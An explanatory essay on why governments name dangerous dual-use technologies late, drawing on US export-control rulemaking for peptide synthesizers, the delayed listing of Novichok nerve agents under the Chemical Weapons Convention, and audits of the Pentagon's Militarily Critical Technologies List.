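# Why governments struggle to name dangerous technologies before they mature

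## What it means to name a dangerous technology, and who is asked to do it

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. For example, a machine that assembles short proteins for drug research can also, in principle, assemble a toxin. A government that wants to keep such machines out of weapons programmes without stopping the drug research has to specify which machines it means before they become common in laboratories. Naming is the official act of identifying a technology or capability as dangerous, precisely enough for someone to act on it.

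In the United States, much of this work falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on dual-use items. Congress expanded the work in 2018 through Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act. The President must now lead an ongoing effort across several departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and the Commerce Department must then control their export.

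### Binding lists, advisory lists and studies

Officials produce three different things when they try to name technologies, and public debate often runs them together.

A control list is a legal list of items, described by technical parameters, that need a licence for export to at least some destinations. The American list for dual-use goods is the Commerce Control List. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD Involvement in the Review and Revision of the Commerce Control List* (2001) describes how it works. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems, each divided into the same five groups: equipment, test and production gear, materials, software, and technology. Each entry has a code. The protein-assembling machine falls under 2B352, where the 2 stands for materials processing and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. Exporters make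 the initial classification themselves by matching their product's characteristics to an entry. They then check the entry's reasons for control against a country chart to see whether the destination requires a licence.

A watch list, or reference list, is only advisory. The best-known American example is the list of "critical and emerging technologies". Eighteen departments, agencies and White House offices drew up the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), which warns that it "should not be interpreted as a priority list" and says that agencies "may consult" it. The law firm Paul, Weiss concluded in *White House Updates List of Critical and Emerging Technologies That Are Significant* that the 2024 list had no direct or immediate effect on export controls or foreign investment reviews.

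The newest version, an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), is somewhat firmer about research. It says agencies should keep a dedicated focus on American leadership in its 14 areas, but it still sets no licence rule. It lists areas where the United States wants to lead rather than dangers, and nuclear energy and crewed spaceflight appear beside directed-energy weapons. BIS reprints the 14 areas on the web page of its *Emerging Technology Division*, but with "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy" where the White House wrote "Artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy". On a control list, a change like that could affect who needs a licence.

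A technology assessment is a study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform lawmakers. Congress defunded its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has produced assessments since 2002. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines technology assessment broadly to include indirect and delayed effects on society, the environment and the economy. Members of Congress and committees request many of the studies, and outside experts advise on them and comment on drafts. Some include policy options, which GAO distinguishes from recommendations because they do not endorse a course of action. An assessment can give legislators a great deal of information about a technology without imposing any new duty on exporters.

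### One item from suspicion to law

The protein machine, formally an automated peptide synthesizer, shows how a technology gets onto the binding list. (Peptides are chains of amino acids, and proteins are long peptides folded into shape.)

Congress outlined the process for identifying these technologies in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the codified text of Section 1758. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part. They must draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments, and the advice of expert committees, and they must consider foreign development of the technology and the harm a control might do to American developers. The public can also comment. Any technology identified this way needs an export licence at least for countries under a US embargo, and the State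 Department must propose controls on it to the relevant group of allied governments.

In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including biotechnology. It raised peptide synthesizers specifically in September 2022, in its *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Section 1758 Technology Export Controls* (2022). Citing scientific papers, BIS itself suspected that the machines could be used to make controlled toxins. Established chemistry reliably made chains of around 50 amino acids, while newer instruments could make chains of more than 100. Most protein toxins already on the control list are longer than 100 amino acids, with an average of 300, but conotoxins range from 10 to 100. BIS asked the public eight questions, including how American machines compared with foreign ones, whether firms selling made-to-order peptides would affect demand for the machines, and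 whether a control would work.

BIS received five comments, which it summarised and answered in its April 2023 proposed rule, *Section 1758 Technology Export Controls on Instruments for the Automated Chemical Synthesis*. One commenter said the machines could not viably make toxins, with the minor exception of conotoxins. Others pointed out that people can make peptides by hand and that most large-scale production is manual. Commenters commonly asked the United States not to act alone, because customers would buy from Europe, where sales were unrestricted. BIS conceded that current machines could make only the shorter toxins, but maintained that these were enough to cause deaths. It promised to work with allies but reserved the right to impose controls before they did.

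Someone then had to write the technical parameter that determined which machines were controlled. The 2023 proposal covered machines that were at least partly automated, could build chains of more than 75 amino acids, and could produce 100 milligrams at 75% purity in a single run. Nobody commented on it. At its 2024 plenary meeting, the Australia Group, a forum of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials, agreed by consensus on a different text. BIS adopted that text on 23 December 2024 in *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). The final entry covers automated machines with a "system synthesis scale" of 1 millimole or more. This scale is the most peptide the instrument can make with its largest compatible reaction vessels.

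The second version dropped the criteria for length and purity, although the original worry was about length. BIS gave no reason for the change in its account of the plenary. A plausible reason is that vessel size is a fixed property of the machine, whereas length and purity depend partly on the operator and the peptide. The two versions cover different machines. At about 110 grams per mole for each amino acid, 1 millimole of a 75-unit chain weighs roughly 8 grams, some eighty times the amount in the proposal. A small instrument that made long chains well would have needed a licence under the first version but may not need one under the second, while a large instrument that makes only short chains is covered by the second version but was not covered by the first.

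The licence rule took effect on the day of publication, a little over two years after the first notice on the machines and six years after the call for comments on biotechnology. BIS expected about 40 licence applications a year.

In this case the allies agreed before the rule took effect. BIS can also impose a control first and seek agreement later. In January 2020 it issued an interim rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), which put a type of AI training software on the list at once and invited comments afterwards. Within a year, the government proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the equivalent forum for conventional arms and dual-use goods (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The members did not reach consensus, and the control lapsed in January 2023 after two extensions.

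Outsiders can take part in this process at several points. Researchers do so at the start, often without knowing it, when officials read their papers. Companies and universities take part at the comment stage. Companies also take part less visibly through technical advisory committees, groups of outside experts, largely from industry, that advise BIS on what to control and how. According to the bureau's page *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*, there are six committees, they deal with technical parameters, and their industry members come from firms whose products are controlled or proposed for control. Members are unpaid and must keep internal deliberations confidential.

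That confidentiality makes it hard to tell afterwards who supplied what. Even the public record on peptide synthesizers is inconsistent. In 2022 BIS wrote that none of the biotechnology comments from 2018 had addressed export controls on the synthesizers, but in 2023 it wrote that five of them had been specific to this technology. BIS may have confused these with the five comments on the 2022 notice, but the published documents are not enough to confirm this.

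### Why the wording matters

In its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), BIS sought comments on fields including "Natural language processing (e.g., machine translation)". A customs officer who had to apply that phrase to a shipment of laptops would have to stop nearly everything or use their own judgement, because spelling checkers, search engines, voice assistants and large language models all process natural language. BIS was looking for specific technologies within each field, and it stated plainly that officials had not yet evaluated them. It did not intend the phrase as a rule, and nobody could act on it until someone narrowed it.

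In 2019, BIS adopted an entry for microwave transistors with a peak power output above 5 watts at frequencies between 8.5 and 31.8 gigahertz. An officer can check those numbers against a data sheet without knowing what the transistor is for. Another entry, from 2020, covers the know-how for polishing 300-millimetre silicon wafers to a flatness of 20 nanometres or better.

Numerical limits can also be hard to apply consistently. Before the December 2024 rule, the list covered toxic gas monitors that could detect chemical agents below 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre. The Australia Group found that its members were not all testing monitors by the same criteria, so it had to define the detection limit statistically, as a signal more than three times the standard deviation of a blank sample. Precise wording also goes out of date. The entry for centrifugal separators described reusable machines,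 so the members had to rewrite it when single-use models with comparable potential for abuse came on the market.

Dangerous AI models are awkward to specify because they have no physical feature to measure, such as the size of a vessel. Officials usually worry about a dangerous capability, something a model can do that would substantially help cause serious harm, such as finding software vulnerabilities at scale. One possible criterion is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is easy to apply but only a rough guide to what the model can do. The other is an evaluation, a structured test of the model's abilities, which measures the danger more directly but requires access to the model and agreement on the test.

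### Five tests of a naming body

It is possible to judge any committee, list or office of this kind by five questions:

1. Did it name the technology early enough for anyone to act?
2. Did it name the technology precisely?
3. Did anyone use the result?
4. How many misses and false alarms did it produce? A miss is a dangerous technology not named in time; a false alarm is one named as dangerous that turns out not to be.
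5. Where did its information come from?

Whether a technology was named early depends on the point of comparison. BIS listed peptide synthesizers before they could make most of the toxins on its list, which was early by that measure, but European suppliers were already selling them freely. Offices that scan for new medical technologies have tried to measure their lead time. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, reviewed 338 technologies that a Spanish programme had flagged between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of its main sources, 31% had gone on to a full assessment, and the programme had spotted all of those three years ahead. That is a respectable lead, but the review covered only technologies the programme had flagged, so it can't show how many it missed.

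The best model for misses and false alarms also comes from medicine. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) scored Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre as if it were a diagnostic test, comparing its predictions with expert opinion of each technology's impact three to five years later. The centre had identified 71% of the technologies that proved important and correctly passed over 73% of those that did not. Yet only 14% of its positive predictions came true, because important technologies are rare. The published rates imply that about 6 in every 100 mattered. The centre would flag 4 of those 6, along with about 25 of the other 94, so most of its alarms were false even though its judgement was fairly good. The 71% is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 36% to 92%.

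Simpson and colleagues thought this accuracy acceptable. It may well be for a health service, where a false alarm leads to little more than an unneeded briefing. But an export control based on a false alarm makes firms lose sales and keeps equipment from researchers. Simpson and colleagues also noted that a warning can reduce the impact it predicts by helping to control a technology's spread. This problem is worse for dangerous technologies, because a control that works makes a true alarm look like a false one.

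The last question matters because a regulator usually knows less about a product than the firm that makes it, and the firm has reason to dislike a licence requirement. Dependence on industry can be measured. Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues traced 20.3% of the Spanish programme's finds to industry, 23.6% to the PubMed database of medical papers and 22.2% to the biomedical press. BIS publishes no such breakdown for the control list.

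Official reviews mostly measure how precise technology lists are and how much they are used. In *Defense Technologies* (2006), GAO examined how officials updated the Pentagon's lists of militarily critical technologies and how agencies used them. It found the lists too broad, out of date and seldom consulted. In 2001, the Department of Defense Inspector General had checked whether reviews happened on schedule and whether parameters were current. The inspectors warned that some developing technologies with military applications "may not have been identified", but they did not count any. Auditors can determine from files and interviews whether a list is precisely worded, current and used. To count the dangerous technologies it missed, they would need a separate record of which technologies later proved dangerous, and neither office set out to compile one.

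## Theory: four explanations for late naming

Officials can name a dangerous technology late for at least four reasons. They may not know of the danger. The firms that make the technology may know much more about it than they do. They may know enough, but expect more trouble from a false alarm than from a missed danger. Or they may keep quiet because naming a danger tells other people about it. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and some of the remedies conflict. Funding more research, for example, would help an official who does not know, but not one who knows and fears complaints.

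### Ignorance

The best-known explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, firms have sunk money into the technology and users depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

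The argument is strong because people often learn what a technology can do only by building it. BIS could hardly have written its notice on peptide synthesizers before chemists had published papers on machines that made long chains. If ignorance is the main cause of late naming, we would expect officials to act soon after good evidence of danger appears. We would also expect them to raise false alarms as well as miss real dangers, because they can't tell which technologies are dangerous.

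Collingridge put less weight on better forecasting than on making decisions that societies can correct, because he accepted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that error is unavoidable. One test of a decision is its control cost, his term for the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be mistaken. If nobody knows that cost in advance, the option with low fixed costs is safer, because less money is lost if it fails. Collingridge therefore favoured many small units over a few large ones, even at some loss of efficiency. He treated long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

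For control lists, this advice favours early controls that expire unless officials renew them, such as the 2020 control on geospatial imagery software. Letting a control expire does not undo all its effects, since an exporter may not win back the customers it lost while the control was in force. But failing to control a technology is often even harder to reverse, because a government cannot recall designs that have already gone abroad.

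Genus and Stirling report that critics of the dilemma fault Collingridge for treating technology as separate from society and for drawing a simple contrast between early and late, which ignores the long middle period when people are still shaping a technology. Their own criticisms are that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology or how those people could gain influence over powerful interests, and that step-by-step correction is hard to reconcile with the large and urgent change that problems such as climate change require. Dangerous technologies raise a further difficulty, because trial and error is sensible only if the first errors are tolerable, and with a nerve agent they may not be.

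A government could understand a danger well and still lack the means to control it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, and divides control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support.

### Firms know more than regulators

Firms usually know more about a technology than their regulators do, and this matters even if nobody lies. Much of the expertise is inside the firms, so an official who wants competent advice has to get it from people whose employers will bear the cost of a control. Collingridge noticed something similar among scientists. Genus and Stirling mention the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

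Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses "information capture" to mean gaining influence over a regulator by supplying too much information, whereas the usual worry is that firms hold information back. Wagner traces the problem to the failure of Congress and the courts to require any filtering of what participants submit. Participants do better by sending too much than too little, and agency staff have to work through all of it. In a shorter version of the article from 2011, Wagner argues that some of the legal doctrines responsible were meant to make agency decisions more open, but in practice the decisions become so intricate that only well-informed insiders can follow them. A small charity or a university laboratory may have every right to take part but too few staff to read the file.

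Withholding and swamping have conflicting remedies. A rule that made firms hand over every test result would help a regulator that lacked information but overwhelm one that already had too much. The two should also leave different evidence. If firms withhold information, their internal records should show that they understood a danger before officials did, and agencies with their own laboratories should name dangers earlier than agencies that rely on what firms submit. If firms swamp the regulator, the public file should be long, technical and mostly written by industry.

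The file on peptide synthesizers is very different, with just five comments. This is only weak evidence against information capture in export control generally, because the market for these machines is small and the advisory committees deliberate in confidence.

### A false alarm has visible victims

Even honest officials who know enough to make a reasonable guess are less likely to hear complaints if they wait than if they act. A company that needs a licence for a harmless product can say which order it lost and how much it was worth, and it can complain to a member of Congress. But when officials fail to list a dangerous technology, nobody knows yet who will be harmed. The harm may come years later, if it comes at all, and few people will connect it with an entry missing from a list.

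A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose that listing a truly dangerous item early saves 100 units of harm, and that listing a harmless one costs 5. If *p* is the probability that the item is dangerous, listing pays when

100*p* > 5(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is greater than 5/105, or about 4.8%. A government with these costs should list many things that will probably turn out to be harmless.

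If each of 45 candidates, the number of technologies in BIS's 2018 call for comments, has a 5% chance of being dangerous, listing all of them brings an expected gain of 45 × 0.05 × 100 = 225. This only slightly exceeds the expected loss from false alarms, which is 45 × 0.95 × 5, or about 214. If the loss per false alarm is 6 instead of 5, the expected loss rises to about 257, more than the gain.

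Some ability to tell the candidates apart changes the result far more than this. If officials could screen technologies as accurately as the British health-scanning centre, which correctly classified 71% of important technologies and 73% of the rest, they would list about 13 of the 45 candidates.

| Policy | Cost of a false alarm | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all 45 | 5 | 225 | 214 | +11 |
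| List all 45 | 6 | 225 | 257 | −32 |
| List only what the screen flags | 5 | 160 | 58 | +102 |
| List only what the screen flags | 6 | 160 | 69 | +90 |

The screen misses some dangerous items, so the benefit falls, but the harm from false alarms falls much more. Security officials may not be able to match that accuracy.

So far the calculation has counted harm to society as a whole. Suppose instead that an official bears the full harm of a false alarm but gets only a tenth of the benefit of a correct listing, because nobody gives credit for an attack that did not happen. The official's threshold is then 5/15, or 33%. A technology with a 20% chance of being dangerous would stay off the list, although listing it would be worth a net 16 units to society. Collingridge's advice helps here too, because if a quick expiry date cut the harm of a false alarm from 5 to 1, the official's threshold would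 fall to about 9%.

The example is much simplified and assumes that the control works. If foreign suppliers keep selling and early listing saves only 20 units instead of 100, society's threshold rises from 4.8% to 20%, and officials who hesitate may be right. The probabilities are also far less certain than they look in the arithmetic. No one can reliably tell a 4% chance of danger from a 6% chance, yet with the original figures the correct decision differs between the two.

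If officials name dangers late mainly because the consequences of listing too much and too little are lopsided, we would expect them to miss more dangers than they would if they weighed both errors neutrally. We would also expect them to be quickest to list items that have no commercial market, since nobody will complain, and to act soon after a disaster, when the victims of a miss are identifiable. At that point the imbalance may even reverse, and officials may list too much.

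### Naming a danger spreads it

A control-list entry precise enough for a customs officer may also help someone looking for a weapon. It confirms that a government takes the danger seriously and, for a chemical, may give the structure of the molecule. This is a good reason for silence when knowledge is what an attacker mainly lacks, but a poor one when the science is already public and the attacker needs a scarce machine. That may be why BIS was willing to explain its worries about peptide synthesizers in an open notice.

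The fear of disclosure also makes it harder for governments to follow the advice to act early and correct mistakes later, because repealing a list entry doesn't erase what readers learned from it.

If this explanation is right, we would expect insiders to know about a danger long before it appears on a public list, to avoid discussing it even after part of the secret is out, and to name it once an attack or a leak has left little to protect. But outsiders can rarely check this explanation, because an agency that was ignorant or afraid of industry can also say that it kept quiet for security reasons.

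Each of the four explanations can account for the same late naming date, and several may apply in a single case, so theory alone cannot show which one dominates. Telling them apart requires evidence of what officials knew and when, which governments seldom publish. For one family of chemical weapons, much of that record is public.

### A test case: the Novichok nerve agents

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a collective name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, has three schedules of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Novichoks were on none of them when the treaty opened for signature in 1993, or when it took effect in April 1997. Public discussion of Novichoks goes back at least to 1995, the date of the earliest report on them cited in *Adding Novichok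 Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022). The former Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov later published structures for them in a memoir, *State Secrets*. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) dates that disclosure to 2009.

The treaty's members acted only after someone used a Novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment on 16 October 2018, according to the decision text in the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021). The members approved it, along with a modified Russian proposal, on 27 November 2019. Kelle writes that the changes took effect on 20 June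 2020, but the official notice from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty, gives 7 June (OPCW 2019). That date is 180 days after the formal notification, as the treaty requires.

Some evidence supports the ignorance explanation. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichoks before the 2013 review of the treaty. Their *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2013) states that they had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of the agents. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, defends that judgement. Published structures contradicted one another, and nobody could independently verify that any of them were the Soviet agents. When the advisers looked again in 2018, they still found no verifiable data on toxicity, treatment or detection.

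But some of the governments the advisers served did know about the agents. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty negotiations, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and publicising a new class of weapon. In Stone's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, a set of excerpts from a 2019 article in *Science*, Koblentz adds that governments worried a listing would force them to regulate the ingredients, which could hamper the chemical industry.

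Both accounts come from Koblentz, so they are not independent. A leaked cable supports them on one point by showing that the silence was deliberate, at least on the American side, though it does not prove the motive. In guidance on Australia Group business, the US State Department (2009) told its diplomats to avoid "any substantive discussion" of Mirzayanov's book or of "Fourth Generation Agents", another name for Novichoks.

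The content of the amendment is even harder to explain by ignorance. The three governments' proposal covered two families of chemicals that, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, Mirzayanov had already described in his book. The Salisbury investigation did supply some new science, since independent laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemical, but governments that knew the book was broadly right could have drafted something similar about nine years earlier.

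Ignorance therefore explains why the scientific advisers were silent, but not why the treaty's best-informed members were. The advisers faced an unusual information asymmetry, since governments rather than firms held the knowledge, and it continued even after the attack. When the organisation's head asked members for information in May 2018, only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent papers and patents, many of which it had already cited when suggesting that Western states had invented the agents.

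We cannot divide the rest of the blame from this case, because the poisoning confirmed the agent, gave the danger visible victims and made much of the secrecy pointless, all within a few months. Fear of disclosure has the best documentary support. Cost to industry looks like a weaker explanation, because the scientific advisers found no commercial use for any of the chemicals they reviewed, although controls on the ingredients might have cost industry more. A secret state weapon is also a limited guide to commercial technologies, where firms usually hold the knowledge.

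Members also had a respectable legal reason for not hurrying. As the advisers stressed in 2013, the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a schedule, so using a Novichok was already illegal. But the delay meant losing declarations and inspections, and part of that loss may be permanent. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that members did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated.

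The drafters found a way to name the agents without pointing to the most useful ones. Kelle estimates that the two families in the joint proposal cover some 300 billion possible molecules, not counting several kinds of variant. The examples printed with them had never appeared in the open literature on Novichoks. Kelle does not say why the sponsors chose those examples, but they may have wanted to avoid giving away a recipe. Russia objected that such a wide definition might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. Russia's own final text for the same two families covered only seven molecules.

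Even the broad version left gaps. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz urged members to widen one of the new entries to cover a whole family and to add another family from Mirzayanov's book. In August, two months after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was still not on any of the schedules.

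## Audits: the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies, 1980 to 2016

In 1980 the US Department of Defense began the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which named technologies that could give an adversary a significant military advantage, and it maintained the list for about thirty years. The list was advisory, so an entry did not by itself oblige anyone to get an export licence. GAO audited the list in 2006 and 2013 and examined it again in 2015, and the Pentagon's inspector general did so in 2016. Unlike the Novichok record, these audits deal mostly with technologies that companies make and sell, and they show in some detail how officials worked.

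### A short list that grew

The idea came from a 1976 report by a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments. The task force argued that selling the Soviet bloc a product mattered less than selling it the knowledge to make one, and that the government could relax most of its controls if it guarded a few critical technologies closely. According to *The Critical Technologies Approach* (Fogleman and Viator, 1990), the armed services then proposed 800 technologies, which officials cut to a working list of 138 that filled less than three pages.

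Two episodes in the late 1970s made a short list hard to defend. Pentagon reviewers approved the export of know-how for a Soviet factory making oil-drilling bits, after finding that the technology was not on their list. A congressional committee then criticised them for interpreting national security too narrowly. In 1979 there were reports that Soviet military units were using trucks from the Kama River factory, which American firms had helped to build on the understanding that it would make civilian vehicles. Being blamed for a miss probably made officials more willing to list too much.

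Congress made the list a legal requirement in September 1979, through the *Export Administration Act of 1979*. The Secretary of Defense had to identify know-how and key equipment that would permit "a significant advance in a military system" of a country under export controls. The list had to be "sufficiently specific" to guide any official deciding on a licence. The first version was due by 1 October 1980, and items that the Defense and Commerce secretaries agreed on would be added to the binding control list. According to Fogleman and Viator, Congress and the Pentagon expected the critical technologies list to be short.

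Within a few years the classified version of the list had more than 700 pages, with another 10,000 pages of documentation. A university representative told Congress in 1983 that it seemed to be "a catalog of all technologies in the country today". The list reportedly included cigar-making machines. Most outsiders could not check this, because the list stayed secret until the Pentagon released a public version in November 1984, as Halloran (1984) reported in *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*.

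The working definition of "militarily critical" explains much of this growth. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, maintained the list under contract. It counted a technology as critical if the main adversaries lacked it and it improved the performance, reliability, maintainability or cost of a military system or a "related strategic product". Fogleman and Viator pointed out that this would cover any civilian technology that made such a system or product cheaper.

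The list's advisory status may also have contributed. The last section suggested that officials list too little because companies complain about lost sales. But an entry on this list cost exporters no sales unless the Commerce Department adopted it, so the experts had little reason to leave things out. The list affected scientists more directly, because agencies also used it as a guide when they restricted unclassified research papers and visits by foreign researchers.

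### How a technology became critical

The institute ran 20 working groups, one for each field from aeronautics to weapons effects, with about 500 members from government, industry and universities. An institute staff member chaired or co-chaired each group. *The Developing Science & Technologies List (DSTL)*, a paper from the institute, describes how the groups decided by consensus which technologies to include. The groups wrote a datasheet for each technology, giving the technical parameter that mattered and the value at which the technology became critical.

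The paper's example is the deformable mirror, whose surface bends hundreds or thousands of times a second to cancel atmospheric blurring. Astronomers use these mirrors to get sharper images, and the same correction helps a laser beam travel further through turbulent air. The draft datasheet set the critical level at positioning faster than 500 times a second, or repositioning to within 20 nanometres, thresholds that are as easy to check as those on a control list.

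The mirror was on a companion list, the Developing Science and Technologies List, which covered technologies expected to matter in five years or more. Entries were supposed to move to the main list as they matured, so the companion list came closer to covering dangerous technologies before they matured. A list of "emerging technologies" had served a similar purpose in the 1980s.

Individual datasheets could therefore be precise even though the whole list was too broad. But the numbers depended on how each group interpreted "militarily critical". One chair told GAO in 2006 that he or she defined the term for the whole group, while others left it to each member's judgement. Participation was voluntary, and several chairs had trouble getting enough time from the experts, even those the Pentagon employed.

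### Why licensing officials did without it

In 1982, when the list was only two years old, the Commerce and State Departments and private companies told GAO that it was not specific enough for daily licensing work. The Pentagon was revising the list every year, so the original problem can't have been that it was out of date.

By 2006 the list was also out of date. GAO compared the dates of updates with the programme's goal of revising every section at least once every four years. It also examined the five most recent updates and interviewed 19 of the 20 Pentagon bodies responsible for checking them. Nine of the main list's 20 sections, including those on weapons, communications and biological warfare, had not changed since 1996. Only half of the companion list's sections had been updated in the previous five years.

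The review of the lists was weak. Eight reviewers said they or their organisations lacked the expertise to judge whether the lists were complete or accurate. Nobody told reviewers what had changed since the last version. If a reviewer sent no comments within 30 days, the programme assumed agreement, although five reviewers told GAO they received the updates and never commented. Programme officials thought the process was working well because they got few comments.

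As a result, the people Congress had intended the list for rarely used it. The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 not to use it for export decisions, or even to judge how important a technology was, though they could consult it as a kind of dictionary. Commerce officials complained that it still contained items they had decided not to control. Microprocessors, for instance, were on the list at performance levels that no longer required a licence.

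Licensing officials consulted experts instead of the list. The Defense Technology Security Administration, which represents the Pentagon on export licences, had 50 engineers and an informal network of experts across the military, industry and research laboratories. Its officials told GAO, for the report *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), that these experts knew more about fast-moving technologies than any reference book could contain.

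The list looks slightly more useful than the audits imply, because members of its working groups had also helped the agency write proposals for the Wassenaar Arrangement. Some of the knowledge behind the list therefore reached export policy through conversation. But an official from the list programme warned that this informal approach left no record for later analysis and did not ensure objective criteria or repeatable results. It also makes auditing harder, because an auditor can't find out later why a network of experts never mentioned a technology.

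### More money, then much less

After the 2006 audit the Pentagon tried seriously to repair the programme, but the improvement did not last. The department doubled the programme's budget, added a search engine and asked users what they needed. In 2008 it issued an instruction that shortened the update cycle from four years to two and told the Defense Technology Security Administration to consult the list.

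| Period | Annual budget | Target for updating each section | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s to 2006 | About $2 million | Every 4 years | 9 of 20 sections unchanged since 1996 |
| Fiscal 2007 to 2011 | About $4 million | Every 4 years, then every 2 | Every section updated at least once, 15 of them in 2009 |
| Fiscal 2012 | $1.49 million | Every 2 years | One section updated, for a report to Congress |

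The funding cut came suddenly. *Militarily Critical Technology Support*, a Department of Defense budget document for fiscal 2011, had planned for $4.7 million to $4.9 million a year until 2015. The cut took effect in fiscal 2012, which began in October 2011, but officials expected it and stopped updating the list beforehand. They also disbanded the working groups. Four sections revised after 2009 never reached users because nobody validated or published them. The programme took the public version offline and put a notice on the restricted version saying it was no longer intended to support decisions about technology.

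Even the larger budget was probably too small for the new schedule. On about $4 million a year for five years, the programme updated its 20 sections roughly once, at around $1 million a section. At that rate, updating ten sections a year, as the two-year rule required, would have cost about $10 million a year. On $1.49 million a year, a full cycle would have taken more than ten years. This average is crude, because the sections differed greatly in size and some had a second update, but it suggests that the Pentagon doubled the frequency of updates without working out the cost.

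The list may have been caught in a cycle. It was too broad to use, so few licensing officials used it. That gave the programme a weak case for money, and without money the list went out of date, which gave officials another reason to ignore it. The first and last steps are well documented. Commerce was complaining about breadth in 1982, before the list had time to age, and programme officials told GAO that they disbanded the working groups for lack of funds. The link between low use and low funding is more of an inference. None of the audits quotes a budget official who cut the programme because nobody used the list, and an internal review before 2006 blamed both tight funding and a lack of support from senior leaders.

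The 2009 update offers some evidence that the list's age was not its main problem. After most sections were updated, Commerce, State and the Defense Technology Security Administration still did not use the list and still said it lacked the detail they needed. They also said that losing the updates had not impeded their work. The evidence would be stronger if GAO had interviewed them in 2009, because by 2012 the new material was three years old.

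### The staff who did use the list

Other parts of the Pentagon found the list more useful. Anti-tamper staff use measures such as software encryption to protect weapons from reverse engineering if they are exported or lost in battle. In 2006 the staff told GAO that the list was at best a starting point. By 2013 they had built it into a tool that helped weapons programmes decide which components needed protection.

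The Defense Security Service, which tracks attempts to steal technology from military contractors, used the list in its 2011 report on foreign targeting. Its analysts wanted a standard set of categories to see which kinds of technology foreign buyers and spies were after. They did not need exact thresholds, so the broad descriptions that annoyed licensing officials suited them well. The Pentagon also used the list's categories in a database of sensitive weapons technology, for a similar reason.

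The list failed at its legal purpose, but it had other users, who were worse off when the updates stopped. A research centre that consulted the list before releasing scientific information kept using the old version because it had found nothing as convenient. GAO warned that this could lead to accidental disclosure, since the list would not include technologies developed after the last update. The Defense Security Service decided to write its own list. It had done so by the time of GAO's *Critical Technologies* (2015), and its analysts added new technologies continually. By then they also said that the old list had been too narrow for them, because it left out non-defence fields such as agriculture.

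Serving all these people with one list would have been difficult. A licensing officer needs a threshold to decide a particular case, while an intelligence analyst can work with a category. Anti-tamper and Commerce officials also pointed out that a more specific list might have to be at least partly secret, and so harder to share with companies and universities.

### Updating by schedule or by event

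The DoD Office of Inspector General (2016) called the list "ineffective", based on interviews and internal documents, and released only a redacted version of its report. The Pentagon had already asked in July 2015 to be relieved of its duty to keep the list. The 1979 Act had expired in 2001, but presidents had kept most of its provisions in force by renewing an emergency order every year, and the Pentagon wanted the next renewal to leave the duty out. The Commerce Department objected that the request would have to be repeated every year and could complicate the renewal of the whole Act. The President renewed the order in August without an exemption, so the Pentagon remained legally responsible for a list it had stopped updating four years earlier.

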